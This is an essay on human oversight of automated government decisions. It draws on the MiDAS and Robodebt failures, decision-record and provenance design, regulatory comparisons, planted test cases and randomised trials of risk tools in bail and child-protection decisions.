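Robodebt generated claims that people owed money, while the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) also generated claims that they had lied. MiDAS determined both whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Its designers intended it to work without human oversight, Bridge Michigan reports.

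Claimants who later sued in federal court alleged that MiDAS compared their claims with employers' records, sometimes after spreading a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire when the figures differed. The form asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits, and why they had believed they were entitled to them. They said anyone who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic fraud finding. These are one side's allegations, but they are consistent with the system's known lack of human oversight.

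The questions would have been of little use even to people who answered them. A claimant could truthfully deny intending to deceive the agency, and the agency would still have two different wage figures. A question such as "Did this employer pay you $900 for the week of 4 March?" would have helped an official find out which figure was right.

The system combined two separate findings, overpayment and fraud. Once the agency had confirmed the correct figure, a discrepancy might show that someone was overpaid. Fraud also requires evidence of what the person knew, which comparing two databases can't provide. An employer may have reported the wages in the wrong week, or the claimant may have reported her pay after tax instead of before it. Neither mistake is fraud, but innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17.

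The Associated Press (2017) reports that a review made public in December 2016 found that 93% of the computer system's fraud determinations were wrong. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that it was re-examining about 28,000 more cases and had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The second batch may have included cases in which staff took part, so the two rates should not be combined. A reversal also does not prove that the person was paid correctly, since some people may have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

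The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In April 2016, the state's auditor reported that the agency still needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people. According to Bridge Michigan, MiDAS had flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. The state agreed to reforms in 2017, settled a class action for $20 million in 2022 and later awarded a $78 million contract to replace the system.

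### The cost of contacting people

Agencies use defaults like these for practical reasons. Robodebt's planners wanted to examine 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken about 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. Writing to everyone and waiting for replies is also slow, and some people will never reply.

But the agency did not need to pursue every discrepancy. Its officers already reviewed the largest ones each year, so the Royal Commission thought they had probably recovered most of the money. Many of the remaining debts may have been too small to cover the cost of collecting them. By raising the threshold, the agency would have shortened the queue without accusing anyone. In the end, DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries because the online system meant to replace them did not work.

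Suppose 600 of the 1,000 claimants above the invented agency's threshold do not answer a letter, roughly the share who did not respond in the Robodebt pilots. If people with correct awards ignore letters as often as everyone else, 330 of the 600 were overpaid and 270 were not. The agency can then compare billing all 600 with having an official check each case with the employer first.

| | Bill everyone who is silent | Check first |
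|---|---|---|
| Real overpayments found | 330 | 248 |
| People wrongly billed | 270 | 14 |
| Cost of checks, at $60 each | $0 | $36,000 |
| Cost of appeals, at $400 each, if half of those wrongly billed appeal | $54,000 | About $3,000 |

*All figures invented.*

Billing everyone finds 82 more overpayments, but it wrongly bills 256 more people and costs the agency about $15,000 more to run. If fewer than about 35% of those wrongly billed appealed, billing everyone would be cheaper to administer. An agency that makes appeals difficult can therefore make a bad default look efficient, and the payments from people who give up will appear in its accounts as savings.

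### Payment and liberty in the meantime

Continuing payments during a review also costs money, but usually much less than managers fear. Suppose the invented agency's average monthly award is $800 and the average overpayment is $100. Suspending all 1,000 flagged awards for a month would withhold $800,000. Only $55,000 of that would be overpayment, because even the 550 overpaid claimants are entitled to most of their award. The agency would owe claimants the other $745,000, or 93%, and they may need it for rent.

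An agency might reasonably act faster if it has specific evidence that someone is using a stolen identity to collect the benefit. Even then, it should suspend only the payments the evidence concerns and have an official examine the case within days.

Detention is different because holding someone while officers check a database match already harms that person. Someone in a cell also can't go home for a birth certificate or phone a former landlord, so a 30-day period to respond would be useless. Officers need evidence beyond the match before they detain anyone, and they should look at whatever the person can show them on the spot. If documents are elsewhere, the agency has to find them within hours, and release the person if it cannot prove its case.

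### A notice for the kitchen worker

Suppose the warehouse has not returned the official's calls. The invented agency writes to the man:

> We have a question about your earnings, but we have not decided that you owe us anything. A government wage record lists $2,400 from Northside Warehouse between 1 April and 30 June. It has your identification number but a different date of birth, and you told us only about your job at the school. If you did earn this money, we may have paid you up to $2,400 too much. A computer model helped select your award for review, but we do not use its score as evidence that you were overpaid. **Did you work for Northside Warehouse in those months?** You can tell us by phone, online, by post or at any office. You do not need to prove that you never worked there. School timesheets may help if you have them, and we can also ask the school for them. We ask that you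 answer within 30 days of receiving this letter. If you need longer or would like help, you can call me on the number below. Your payments will continue while we check. If we do not hear from you, we will try to reach you another way and keep trying to contact the warehouse. We will not treat silence as agreement. If we decide that you were overpaid, we will send you the amount for each month, our evidence and our reasons. You can then ask a different official to review the decision, or appeal to a tribunal, and we will not collect the money while you do so.

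*Invented agency, invented letter. An official's name and direct phone number follow.*

The 30 days match the American Computer Matching Act's default for programmes that set no period of their own. They begin when he receives the letter, so the agency has to confirm that he did. An unopened message in an old online account does not count as receipt.

The agency also tells him about the different date of birth, which is the weakest point in its evidence. If he is telling the truth, the date may let him explain that someone else has been using his number. Some investigators would prefer to withhold it in case a dishonest claimant uses it to invent an excuse, but a false denial would gain him little because the agency still plans to check with the warehouse. An agency does sometimes have a good reason to withhold a detail, such as the name of an informant.

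## Recording how the decision was reached

If the kitchen worker asks for a review or appeals, someone who has never met him will have to work out what the agency knew and did. By then, the official who wrote to him may have changed jobs and the warehouse may have corrected its records. An auditor tracing a faulty wage file has the same difficulty with hundreds of cases at once. Both will depend on the decision record, which has to let them reconstruct:

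- the information the agency held when it decided, and how old it was
- the algorithm's output, and how much of it the official saw
- what the official examined, and whether that was before or after seeing the output
- the evidence and the authority behind the determination
- what the agency told the person, and what changed later.

### What a system log leaves out

Most case software keeps an automatic log of events. For the woman whose payslips matched her award, the log might contain four lines.

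| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 September, 02:10 | Model scores renewal at 38% and sets flag |
| 16 September, 09:00 | Official 114 opens case |
| 16 September, 09:30 | Flag appears on screen |
| 16 September, 09:45 | Official 114 changes status to "renewed" |

*Invented agency, invented log.*

These four lines would be the same whether the official compared 12 payslips with the award and phoned the employer, or only opened the file and renewed the award on a hunch.

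An explanation of the model would not help much either, because it could show which features raised the score to 38% but not whether anyone opened the payslips. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that problems with a decision often start outside the model, for example in the purpose people use it for. They describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people responsible for a system don't think to record the human steps.

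The alternative they propose, reviewability, comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public decision is much more concerned with whether the process was correct than with whether the result was. An official may take advice but may not delegate the decision entirely. The official must consider all the relevant information, ignore what is irrelevant and not rely on incorrect facts. A judge can check most of this without understanding how the model works, if the agency kept the inputs, the output and a record of what the official considered.

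Cobbe and her colleagues also insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. The invented agency's manual requires officials to make a provisional finding before the flag appears, but only a time stamp can show that the official on this case did so.

### A completed decision record

The woman's renewal was in band A, and her payslips defeated the flag. Her full record looks like this.

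| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source data | Award file: income of $1,450 a month, last changed 3 March 2026. Government wage record: covers April to June, filed 20 July, fetched 14 September |
| Model and threshold | Renewal model 4.2, in use since 1 July. Threshold of 15.6%, approved by the director of benefits on 24 June |
| Output produced | Score of 38%, flag set, no matched record |
| Output displayed | At 09:30: "Flagged by the model. Of every 100 flagged awards, 45 turn out to be correct. No matched record." Score hidden |
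| Trigger | Score at or above the threshold |
| Reviewer and authority | Official 114, authorised since 2 February to renew awards and clear flags. No earlier work on this case |
| Evidence examined | 09:02 to 09:13: 12 payslips, September 2025 to August 2026. 09:16: phone call to the employer, with a note of the call |
| Provisional finding | 09:28: "Correct", citing the payslips and the call. Locked before the flag appeared |
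| Conflicting evidence | The flag suggests an overpayment. The payslips and the employer support the award |
| Resolution | Flag cleared. Ground: a relevant fact the model lacked. No second official required |
| Reasons | "All 12 payslips agree with the income on the award. The employer confirmed by phone that there were no other payments." |
| Determination | 09:45: award renewed for 12 months |
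| Notice | Letter delivered 21 September: award renewed, and a model had selected it for review |
| Later changes | 2 October: employer corrects August pay to $1,462. The difference is below the $50 that triggers a review, so the award stays the same |

*Invented agency, invented case.*

The software can fill in most of these fields. The official types only the provisional finding, the note of the call and two sentences of reasons.

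Each source needs several dates. The wage record covers a period that ended on 30 June, but the agency fetched it on 14 September. If the agency recorded only the second date, information almost 11 weeks old would look current.

The record has separate entries for the output produced and the output displayed because they differ. If it contained only the output produced, a tribunal might assume that the official had seen the 38%. Recording what staff saw also helps researchers. The study of Allegheny County's faulty scores, for example, depended on knowing which scores the screeners had seen.

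Software can record that the official had the payslips open for 11 minutes, but not that the official read them. The lack of any record that they were opened is more useful evidence, because an official who never opened the payslips cannot have compared them with the award.

One person's record also can't show how the agency came to use this model. Cobbe and her colleagues divide the process into 12 steps, starting with procurement and the definition of the problem and ending with audit and disclosure. Early decisions, such as how to fill in missing values, can affect every case. If the invented agency replaces a blank income field with an average, it should record that choice once, in a file about the model, along with the options it rejected. Each decision record then needs only the model's version number for a reader to find that file.

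### Following the chain back to its sources

Decision provenance connects the entries in the record, so that a reader can trace a determination back through each system and person to the source data. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) adapted the idea from science, where researchers record their data and calculations so that others can reproduce the results. They compare it to tracking parts through a supply chain. They are mainly concerned with data that passes between organisations, because each organisation usually loses sight of the data once it leaves. A later paper, *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021), includes system settings, business processes and the state of the workflow among the things to record.

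An agency doesn't have to invent its own way of describing these links. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a model called PROV. It has three basic parts:

- An **entity** is a thing, such as a payslip, a score or a letter.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. A review is an activity.
- An **agent** is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or an entity. One agent can act on behalf of another, as an official does for an agency.

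In these terms, the woman's case is a chain of activities.

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | Employer's wage report | Agency's copy of the wage record | Data team |
| Scoring | Award file, wage record, model 4.2 | Score of 38% | Model team |
| Selection | Score, threshold | Flag | Case software, on behalf of the director of benefits |
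| First reading | Award file, payslips, note of the call | Provisional finding | Official 114 |
| Final decision | Provisional finding, payslips, note of the call, flag | Determination | Official 114, on behalf of the agency |
| Notification | Determination | Letter | Correspondence team |

*Invented agency, invented case.*

PROV's links point backwards in time, so a reader can trace the determination to the activity that generated it, then to what that activity used and where those inputs came from. Here, the payslips, the wage record and the phone call all lead back to one employer, so one payroll mistake could make all three wrong. The official's finding was still reasonable, because a verified payslip is strong evidence and nothing in the file suggested other income. But anyone who reopened the case would know to ask for a bank statement instead of phoning the employer again.

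The agency can also follow the chain forwards. Staff could start with the wage file the agency imported twice, for example, and list every score that used it, every flag that followed and every person who now owes money as a result. Singh and colleagues suggest tracing the effects of a faulty sensor this way. They would also let software act on provenance automatically, for example by rejecting data past its expiry date.

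A provenance link can show that the final decision used both the payslips and the flag, but not which of them persuaded the official. This matters a great deal in disputed cases, so the record still needs written reasons. Both research papers propose frameworks but do not test them in a working agency, and Cobbe and her colleagues call for more research on how to put theirs into practice.

### Keeping the record intact

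A record is of little use if someone can quietly change it. Append-only storage prevents this by letting staff add entries but not edit or delete earlier ones. When the woman's employer corrected her August pay, the software added the new figure and kept the old one, so a reader can still see what the official knew on 16 September.

To make tampering visible, the software can calculate a hash for each entry, a short string of characters derived from the contents. Changing even one digit of the contents produces a completely different hash. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changed the woman's score from 38% to 12%, the hash of that entry would no longer match the copy in the next one. A person who controlled the whole store could recalculate every later hash, so the agency should send the latest one to an outside body, such as its auditor, every day.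 These measures don't stop an official from entering false information to begin with.

Time stamps should come from the server, since an official can type any date into a form. If a phone call took place at 09:16 and the official wrote it up at 11:00, the record needs both times.

The agency also has to keep old versions of the model, the threshold, the code that prepares the data and the wording on the screen. It should store the inputs as the model received them, because fetching them again later may return corrected figures. If a language model summarizes an interview, the agency has to save the summary itself, because the same model can produce a different one the second time and the vendor may withdraw the model.

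Vendors often hold the logs as well as the model. Cobbe and her colleagues cite an Australian applicant who could not get information about how an automated system had calculated rent subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it. An agency should therefore settle access to both the logs and the model in the contract. The 2023 version of Canada's directive, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, requires departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of proprietary components. The government must keep the right to test these components for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders review them. The invented agency also requires a monthly copy of all logs in a format it can read without the vendor's software, so it keeps them when the contract ends.

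Keeping more data increases the risk to the people it describes. A payslip may reveal sick leave, a union subscription or a court-ordered deduction. Cobbe and her colleagues warn that detailed records could expose marginalised people if they leak, and could attract the interest of law enforcement agencies. They would keep only information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the person who will need it. Thousands of pages of raw logs would not meet those criteria, even if every line were accurate.

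To limit the risk, the invented agency stores a link to each original document and its hash in the record, and keeps the original for as long as the record. Copying 12 documents into each of its 3,700 reviews would create 44,400 duplicates a year (invented figures). Officials can open only the cases assigned to them, and the software logs everyone who opens a record. The EDPS also recommends hiding sensitive details that a reviewer does not strictly need.

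One way to reconcile append-only storage with deleting personal data on time is to encrypt each person's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The encrypted entries and their hashes remain, but nobody can read the entries.

The record also contains a minute-by-minute account of an official's working day. If managers used it to rank officials by speed, staff would learn to open every document quickly, and the entries would lose most of their value as evidence. The agency should let managers use individual timings only to investigate a specific concern.

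### What the rules would capture

None of the four sets of rules below clearly requires a record as full as the woman's.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to keep logs. In the 2024 text, Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that made the system, to keep any logs it controls. Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, which here would be the benefits agency. Both must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, will not apply to a standalone benefits model until 2 December 2027.

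For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. It has no such list for a benefits model, so an agency could probably comply with something like the four-line log. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a benefits dispute. Under Robodebt, the Australian government asked people about earnings from as long as five years earlier, and a log kept for only six months would no longer have existed. A fairer rule would bar an agency from reclaiming money for any period whose records it has destroyed.

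Canada's 2023 directive requires departments to document the decisions of automated systems and to keep the data those systems use and generate traceable. A November 2024 draft from the Government of Canada would require departments to document "assessments" as well, which would cover cases where the system produces only an assessment and an officer makes the final decision. Departments would also have to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides.

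The questionnaire that sets a Canadian system's impact level is more detailed. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions about whether the audit trail identifies the exact version used for each decision, the authorised decision-maker and every recommendation the system made, and whether the department logs overrides. These are mitigation questions, so a department that answers "no" appears to lose points without breaking a rule. None of them covers which documents the officer read.

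Under the ICO's draft guidance, an organisation should use a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points, and should understand why the system rejected any alternatives. When someone challenges a decision, the organisation should also record how a person reviewed it. This advice and the safeguards it explains do not cover an agency that claims meaningful human involvement. But such an agency has the greatest need for a record of what its officials did, because it would struggle to prove its claim without one.

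Oregon gives its agencies the most discretion. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a template dated 16 June, requires them to specify what staff must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. Agencies need to log the reviewer and the content only "if deemed appropriate". For many uses, an existing step such as signing a document or closing a ticket is enough. That is sensible for an internal memo, where a separate log would waste time. The template requires more detailed safeguards for higher-risk uses but does not list what an agency should record about them, and a tribunal would learn even less from a closed ticket than from the four-line log.

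| Item | EU AI Act | Canada | ICO draft | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Probably, as a logged event | Yes | Key decision points | Only if the agency keeps a review log |
| Exact system version | Not specified | In the questionnaire | Not specified | Not specified |
| Reviewer | Only for remote biometric identification | In the questionnaire | Implied, when someone challenges a decision | Only if the agency keeps a review log |
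| Overrides | Not specified | In the questionnaire and the 2024 draft | Not specified | Not specified |
| Documents opened and provisional finding | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Minimum retention | Six months | Depends on other federal rules | Not specified | Not specified |

An agency could therefore follow these rules and still omit the two entries that best show independent judgement. The EDPS's voluntary checklist goes further in one respect by calling for clear evidence that every decision can be traced to its grounds.

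### How records fail, and how to test them

An official may decide on instinct and fill in the reasons a week later, when a complaint arrives. By then the official knows which reasons would sound best. An auditor can check for this by comparing when the official signed the decision, entered the reasons, and first opened each cited document. A document that the official first opened after signing cannot have supported the decision. Late entries are sometimes honest, so the software should accept them and label them as late.

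An official may sign a rationale copied from the model's explanation, such as "Irregular earnings indicate a higher risk of overpayment." The principal-basis test applies here too. The reasons should contain at least one fact from the evidence, such as an amount or a phone call, that the output did not supply. A program that compares wording can flag suspicious cases, but a person has to read them because officials may have good reasons to use standard phrases.

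**Overwritten scores.** Some software keeps only the latest score. If an official corrects a claimant's income and reruns the model, the score that triggered the review disappears. Staff may also rerun a model out of curiosity, as some of Allegheny's screeners did. To test for this, the agency can score a dummy case, change the income, score it again and look for the first score. It should also rerun 50 old cases with the stored model version and inputs. If the model always gives the same answer to the same inputs, any difference from the recorded scores means that the agency has lost or changed something.

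When an official ignores a flag, there may be no action for the software to record. The EDPS recommends recording every override, but staff may not consider ignoring an advisory flag an override. An agency can check for missing records by comparing the number of flags in the model's log each month with the number of decision records that give a result for a flag.

At the invented agency, both totals should be 1,000 over a year. If the agency recorded only upheld flags, it would have 435 records, 413 of them for real overpayments. The model would seem to be right about 95% of the time, even though 45% of the people it flagged had been paid correctly. The records would also omit the roughly 138 overpayments that officials cleared by mistake.

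## Checking whether the review works

Suppose the invented agency keeps every record it should, and at the end of the year its director sees that officials cleared 565 of the 1,000 flags above the threshold. This override rate of 56.5% is not enough on its own to show that staff think for themselves or that the model works poorly.

### What an override rate leaves out

Officials who examined every file and officials who tossed a weighted coin could both arrive at 56.5%.

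| | Officials who examine the files | Officials who clear flags at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flags cleared | 565 | 565 |
| Real overpayments found | 413 | 239 |
| Real overpayments cleared by mistake | 138 | 311 |
| Claimants wrongly found overpaid | 22 | 196 |

*All figures invented. Rows are rounded.*

Real override rates are just as hard to interpret. Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court or be arrested again. In the Dane County trial, the judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where the judge received it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 52% in four Utah counties. When they differed, the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision in Dane County and more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. Each jurisdiction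 turns the scores into recommendations in its own way, so the gap between the two rates may reflect local policy as much as the judges. Neither rate shows whether the judges or the recommendations were right.

The EDPS checklist suggests measuring override frequency together with the error detection rate, and reporting both to management. The detection rate is harder to obtain because somebody has to know which flags were wrong.

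### Ninety flags upheld out of a hundred

Suppose 35 of 100 flagged awards contain an overpayment, and officials review all 100 and uphold 90 of the flags. At most 35 of those 90 can be right, so officials have wrongly upheld at least 55. If the 10 flags they cleared were all real overpayments, they have wrongly upheld 65. The agency can therefore work out, without rechecking any files, that officials wrongly upheld between 55 and 65 flags.

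In general, if officials uphold *U* flags and *E* of the flagged cases contain an error, at least *U* − *E* of the upheld flags are wrong. This formula can reveal a bad review, but a minimum of zero doesn't show that the review was good. If officials had upheld 35 flags, the minimum would be zero, but some or all of those flags could still have been wrong.

To find *E*, the agency needs an independent re-review by an official who does not know the original finding or the score. Re-reviewing a random sample takes less work than re-reviewing every flagged award, but it adds uncertainty. If 35 of 100 sampled awards contained an overpayment, the share among all flagged awards could plausibly be from 26% to 45%. Even at 45%, officials who upheld 90% of flags would be wrong about at least 45 of every 100 people flagged.

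The second official makes mistakes too. At the invented agency, reviewers find 75% of real overpayments and report one in 5% of correct awards. On average, they would report 29.5 overpayments among 100 awards that really contained 35. The agency can correct for this:

(0.295 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.35

The correction requires both error rates, and the agency can estimate them only from cases whose answers it already knows.

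### Planting cases with known answers

One way to get such cases is to make them. The EDPS recommends regularly introducing simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, provided that the test does not affect individuals or impair the staff's work. It leaves the method to each institution. The invented agency does it this way:

1. **Build a fictional claimant.** Staff start from a closed case and change the name, dates, employer and amounts until nobody could recognise the original. They use an identification number that no real person can hold, and they never alter a live award.
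2. **Settle the answer first.** Two senior officials agree on the correct finding. The agency plants 100 wrong flags a year and 50 correct ones, because an official who cleared everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
3. **Seal the file off.** A hidden marker blocks payments, letters, debts and requests to outside databases. The employer's phone number reaches a member of the audit team, who plays the payroll clerk.
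4. **Put it in the ordinary queue.** The file counts towards the official's daily limit of nine, and the software holds it back if a real claimant would have to wait longer.
5. **Reveal it and remove it.** Once the official signs, the software gives the right answer. The agency excludes the file from its ordinary statistics and from any data it uses to train the model.

*Invented agency, invented procedure.*

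Officials know the queue contains test files, but not which ones they are. The agency asks them afterwards which files they suspected were tests. If they can usually tell, their detection rate probably overstates how well they review real files.

Suppose they catch 40 of the 100 wrong flags. A different 100 would have produced a slightly different result, and the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, estimates how different. Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% range:

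(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.40 and *n* = 100, this becomes (0.419 ± 0.098) / 1.038, or about 31% to 50%. If the agency had planted only 20 wrong flags and officials had caught 8, the range would be 22% to 61%, which is too wide to be very useful.

A detection rate of 40% would mean that officials wrongly uphold 60% of the flags on correct awards, affecting about 270 people a year. Given the range for the detection rate, the number could be between about 225 and 310. That is far more than the agency's plans assume, which is 5% of these flags, or about 22 people a year.

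That range accounts only for chance variation. If all 100 planted errors involved duplicate wage files, the agency would learn little about whether officials notice a stolen identity. The agency should therefore plant the kinds of errors that have hurt real claimants, in roughly their actual proportions.

Some agencies can't safely run such a test live. A child-protection team could discuss a fictional referral, but somebody would have to stop the case before an investigator drove to the address. For arrests and detention, the test only makes sense as a training exercise on closed cases.

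### Time, appeals and differences between people

**Time per case** can show which reviews were too short to include the required work. It is most useful when compared with officials' results on the planted cases. If officials catch as many errors in 25 minutes as in 45, the agency can shorten the review. If they miss most of the errors when they work fast, the agency has a workload problem.

Reversals on appeal identify people whom the agency wronged, but their number depends on who appeals. In an invented example, an agency wrongly bills 22 people, half of them appeal and win, and it records 11 reversals. It would record about the same number if it wrongly billed 108 people but made appealing so difficult that only a tenth of them appealed and won. The agency should therefore re-review a random sample of the findings that nobody challenged.

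**Differences between reviewers** mean little unless the software assigns files at random. Suppose it does, and two officials review 500 flags each. If one upholds 190 and the other upholds 245, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. That is reason enough to have a third person reread some of the files, as the override rule provides.

**Differences between groups** are easy to misread because groups can have different base rates. To avoid this problem, the agency can plant two copies of a wrongly flagged file that are identical except for one detail, such as a name associated with an ethnic minority, and send them to different officials. If officials uphold the flag more often on one version across many pairs, the difference comes from the review, not the claimants.

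The EDPS also suggests auditing a set share of decision logs, such as 10%, including favourable outcomes. For the invented agency, that is 370 reviews a year. Checking the logs for missing entries would be quick, but re-reviewing all 370 files would take about 278 hours, and the agency has only 225 available. The 150 planted cases take 112.5 hours, and re-reviewing 100 real files takes another 75. If that leaves too little time for second checks, the agency can raise its threshold slightly and review fewer low-scoring renewals.

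### Trials in Dane County and Utah

Excellent reviewers might do equally well without the algorithm. To find out, an agency has to compare similar cases handled with and without it, and the fairest method is to choose at random which cases use the algorithm.

In Dane County, a court employee gave each case a number in order of arrival. If the last digit was even, the judge received a printout with the PSA's scores, its recommendation and the criminal history they were based on, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The court assigned cases this way for 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

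The judge went against the tool's advice less often when given the printout. In the interim data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the printout reduced how often the judge required cash bail against the tool's advice from 9.4% of cases to 7.4%, and how often the judge released people against its advice from 20.7% to 17.1%. But the final results, summarised in *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report* by Danser, Greiner and colleagues, show no corresponding change in new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

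An agency that measured only agreement would have counted this as a modest success. But the trial covers a single county, and its published analyses rest on very few decision-makers. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the county's data to simulate several judges and illustrate how their biases could change the measured effect, but it does not present the simulation as a statistical finding. The results were also slow to arrive. The county's justice council heard them in January 2024, according to Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

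The Utah trial is newer and larger, with 9,855 cases. Imai and colleagues randomised by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. They analysed only first arrests. Judges decided from paper files without a hearing. They required cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of cases without the tool and 46.1% with it.

Whether that was an improvement depends on how much harm one attributes to bail. The researchers gave many different weights to the harm of cash bail, a new arrest and unnecessary detention, then calculated which set of decisions came out better under each combination. As the weight on bail rose, decisions made with the tool came out better under a wider range of assumptions. The study has no single answer because data can't determine how much weight a week in jail should have.

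*Triage Score* also identifies a weakness in risk scores generally. Two defendants who are equally likely to be arrested again if released get the same score, even if bail would prevent only one of the arrests. Some of the paper's comparisons assume that the researchers saw everything the judges saw, which is more plausible in Utah than in most places because the researchers obtained the files. The results are still from a preprint, and the trial left out people whose out-of-state records Utah's software could not read.

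### A trial in child protection

The most encouraging evidence comes from a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a tool much like Allegheny's, which scores a child's risk of being removed from home on a scale of 1 to 20. The trial randomised 4,681 children by household over 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, and no score set a default decision. The teams could see the score for roughly half the households, and they recorded consulting it in at least 73% of those decisions.

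Grimon and Mills measured outcomes using statewide hospital records, so the results did not depend on the agency's opinion of its own work. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into one index of harm.

| Outcome, with the tool available | Change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | Down 0.05 standard deviations | *p* = 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions with an injury | Down 21% | *p* = 0.068 |
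| Children in the worst 1% for harm | Down 60% | *p* = 0.004, but not planned in advance |
| Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income | Smaller | Not statistically significant |

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. The main result narrowly meets the usual standard of 0.05, and the fall in injuries narrowly misses it.

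The teams chose different families to investigate, but did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring children. Children they did not investigate came to less harm afterwards than the equivalent children in the control group, and investigators who did visit were more likely to find injuries. The teams' notes suggest that a summary of the family's history freed them to discuss what had changed. They also knew the current allegation, which was important information that the score did not use.

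Auditors who checked only agreement rates would have missed this. They would have found that the score barely affected whom the teams investigated, and might have recommended making high scores binding. Grimon and Mills estimated that such a rule would add little once teams had the tool. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it.

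The trial has several limitations. The researchers chose the combined index after registering its six components, and hospital visits are an imperfect measure of abuse. Only 170 of the children were recorded as Black, so the findings on race are uncertain. The study is also part of a research programme led partly by the tool's developer. For legal reasons, the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the comparison with full automation is an estimate.

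The invented agency could run a trial by randomly choosing the claimants whose flags officials see only after making a provisional finding. With 500 flagged claimants in each group, about 225 in each would have correct awards. If seeing the flag doubled wrong findings from 5% to 10%, the agency would have only about an even chance of detecting the increase, even if every re-review were correct. The agency would need to run the trial for several years or join with other agencies.

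### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments have been relying on a safeguard that does not work. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Few of them cite evidence that oversight protects anyone. In his view, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

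His second criticism is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. It makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing, before it uses an algorithm, why an algorithm suits the decision at all. The agency would also have to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval.

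The Colorado trial is the best evidence against Green's general claim, since it suggests that people with discretion and independent information can use an algorithm well. His claim also fits bail decisions better than benefit decisions, where an official can check the facts. A review also has purposes besides accuracy, such as letting a claimant explain her circumstances before her award ends. Green partly accepts this, and he does not want to leave decisions to machines.

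None of these replies gives an agency a reason to skip the evidence. Grimon and Mills could defend the Colorado teams' discretion because they had tested it. An agency with Dane County's results could not meet Green's standard, because the tool did not measurably improve anything. In Utah, the public review would be the more important stage, because the verdict depends on how people value liberty and safety.

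Good evidence about oversight comes from real staff handling real cases, so an agency can't collect it before using the algorithm. Approval in stages would solve most of this problem. The agency would first test its reviewers on closed and planted cases, then run a randomised pilot in which no payment changes because of the output alone, and seek full approval only once it has the results. The agency should examine its existing process just as closely, because officials working without an algorithm also make mistakes that nobody has counted.

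### When the invented agency changes or stops the system

Measurements are of little use if managers can explain away every bad result, so the invented agency sets its rules before the year begins and sends the results to its outside auditor.

| Finding | Action | Condition for reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest-scoring renewals under review contain fewer overpayments than the break-even share | Raise the threshold | A new sample just below the threshold exceeds the break-even share |
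| Officials catch 84 or fewer of 100 planted wrong flags | Find the cause and retrain; a second official checks every adverse finding | Officials catch at least 90 of a new 100 |
| No group of high-scoring renewals reaches the break-even share | Reduce the flag to advice and take it off reviewers' screens | A revised model passes a trial on closed cases |
| One fault produces wrong findings against three people, or any payment stops before a review is finished | Suspend the flag that day and restore the payments | A named manager confirms the repair, and everyone affected has their money |

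*Invented agency, invented rules.*

The number 84 comes from the Wilson interval. If officials catch 84 of 100, the upper end of the 95% interval is just below 90%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a result this low. The agency should find the cause before retraining officials, because retraining would not help those who had too little time per file.

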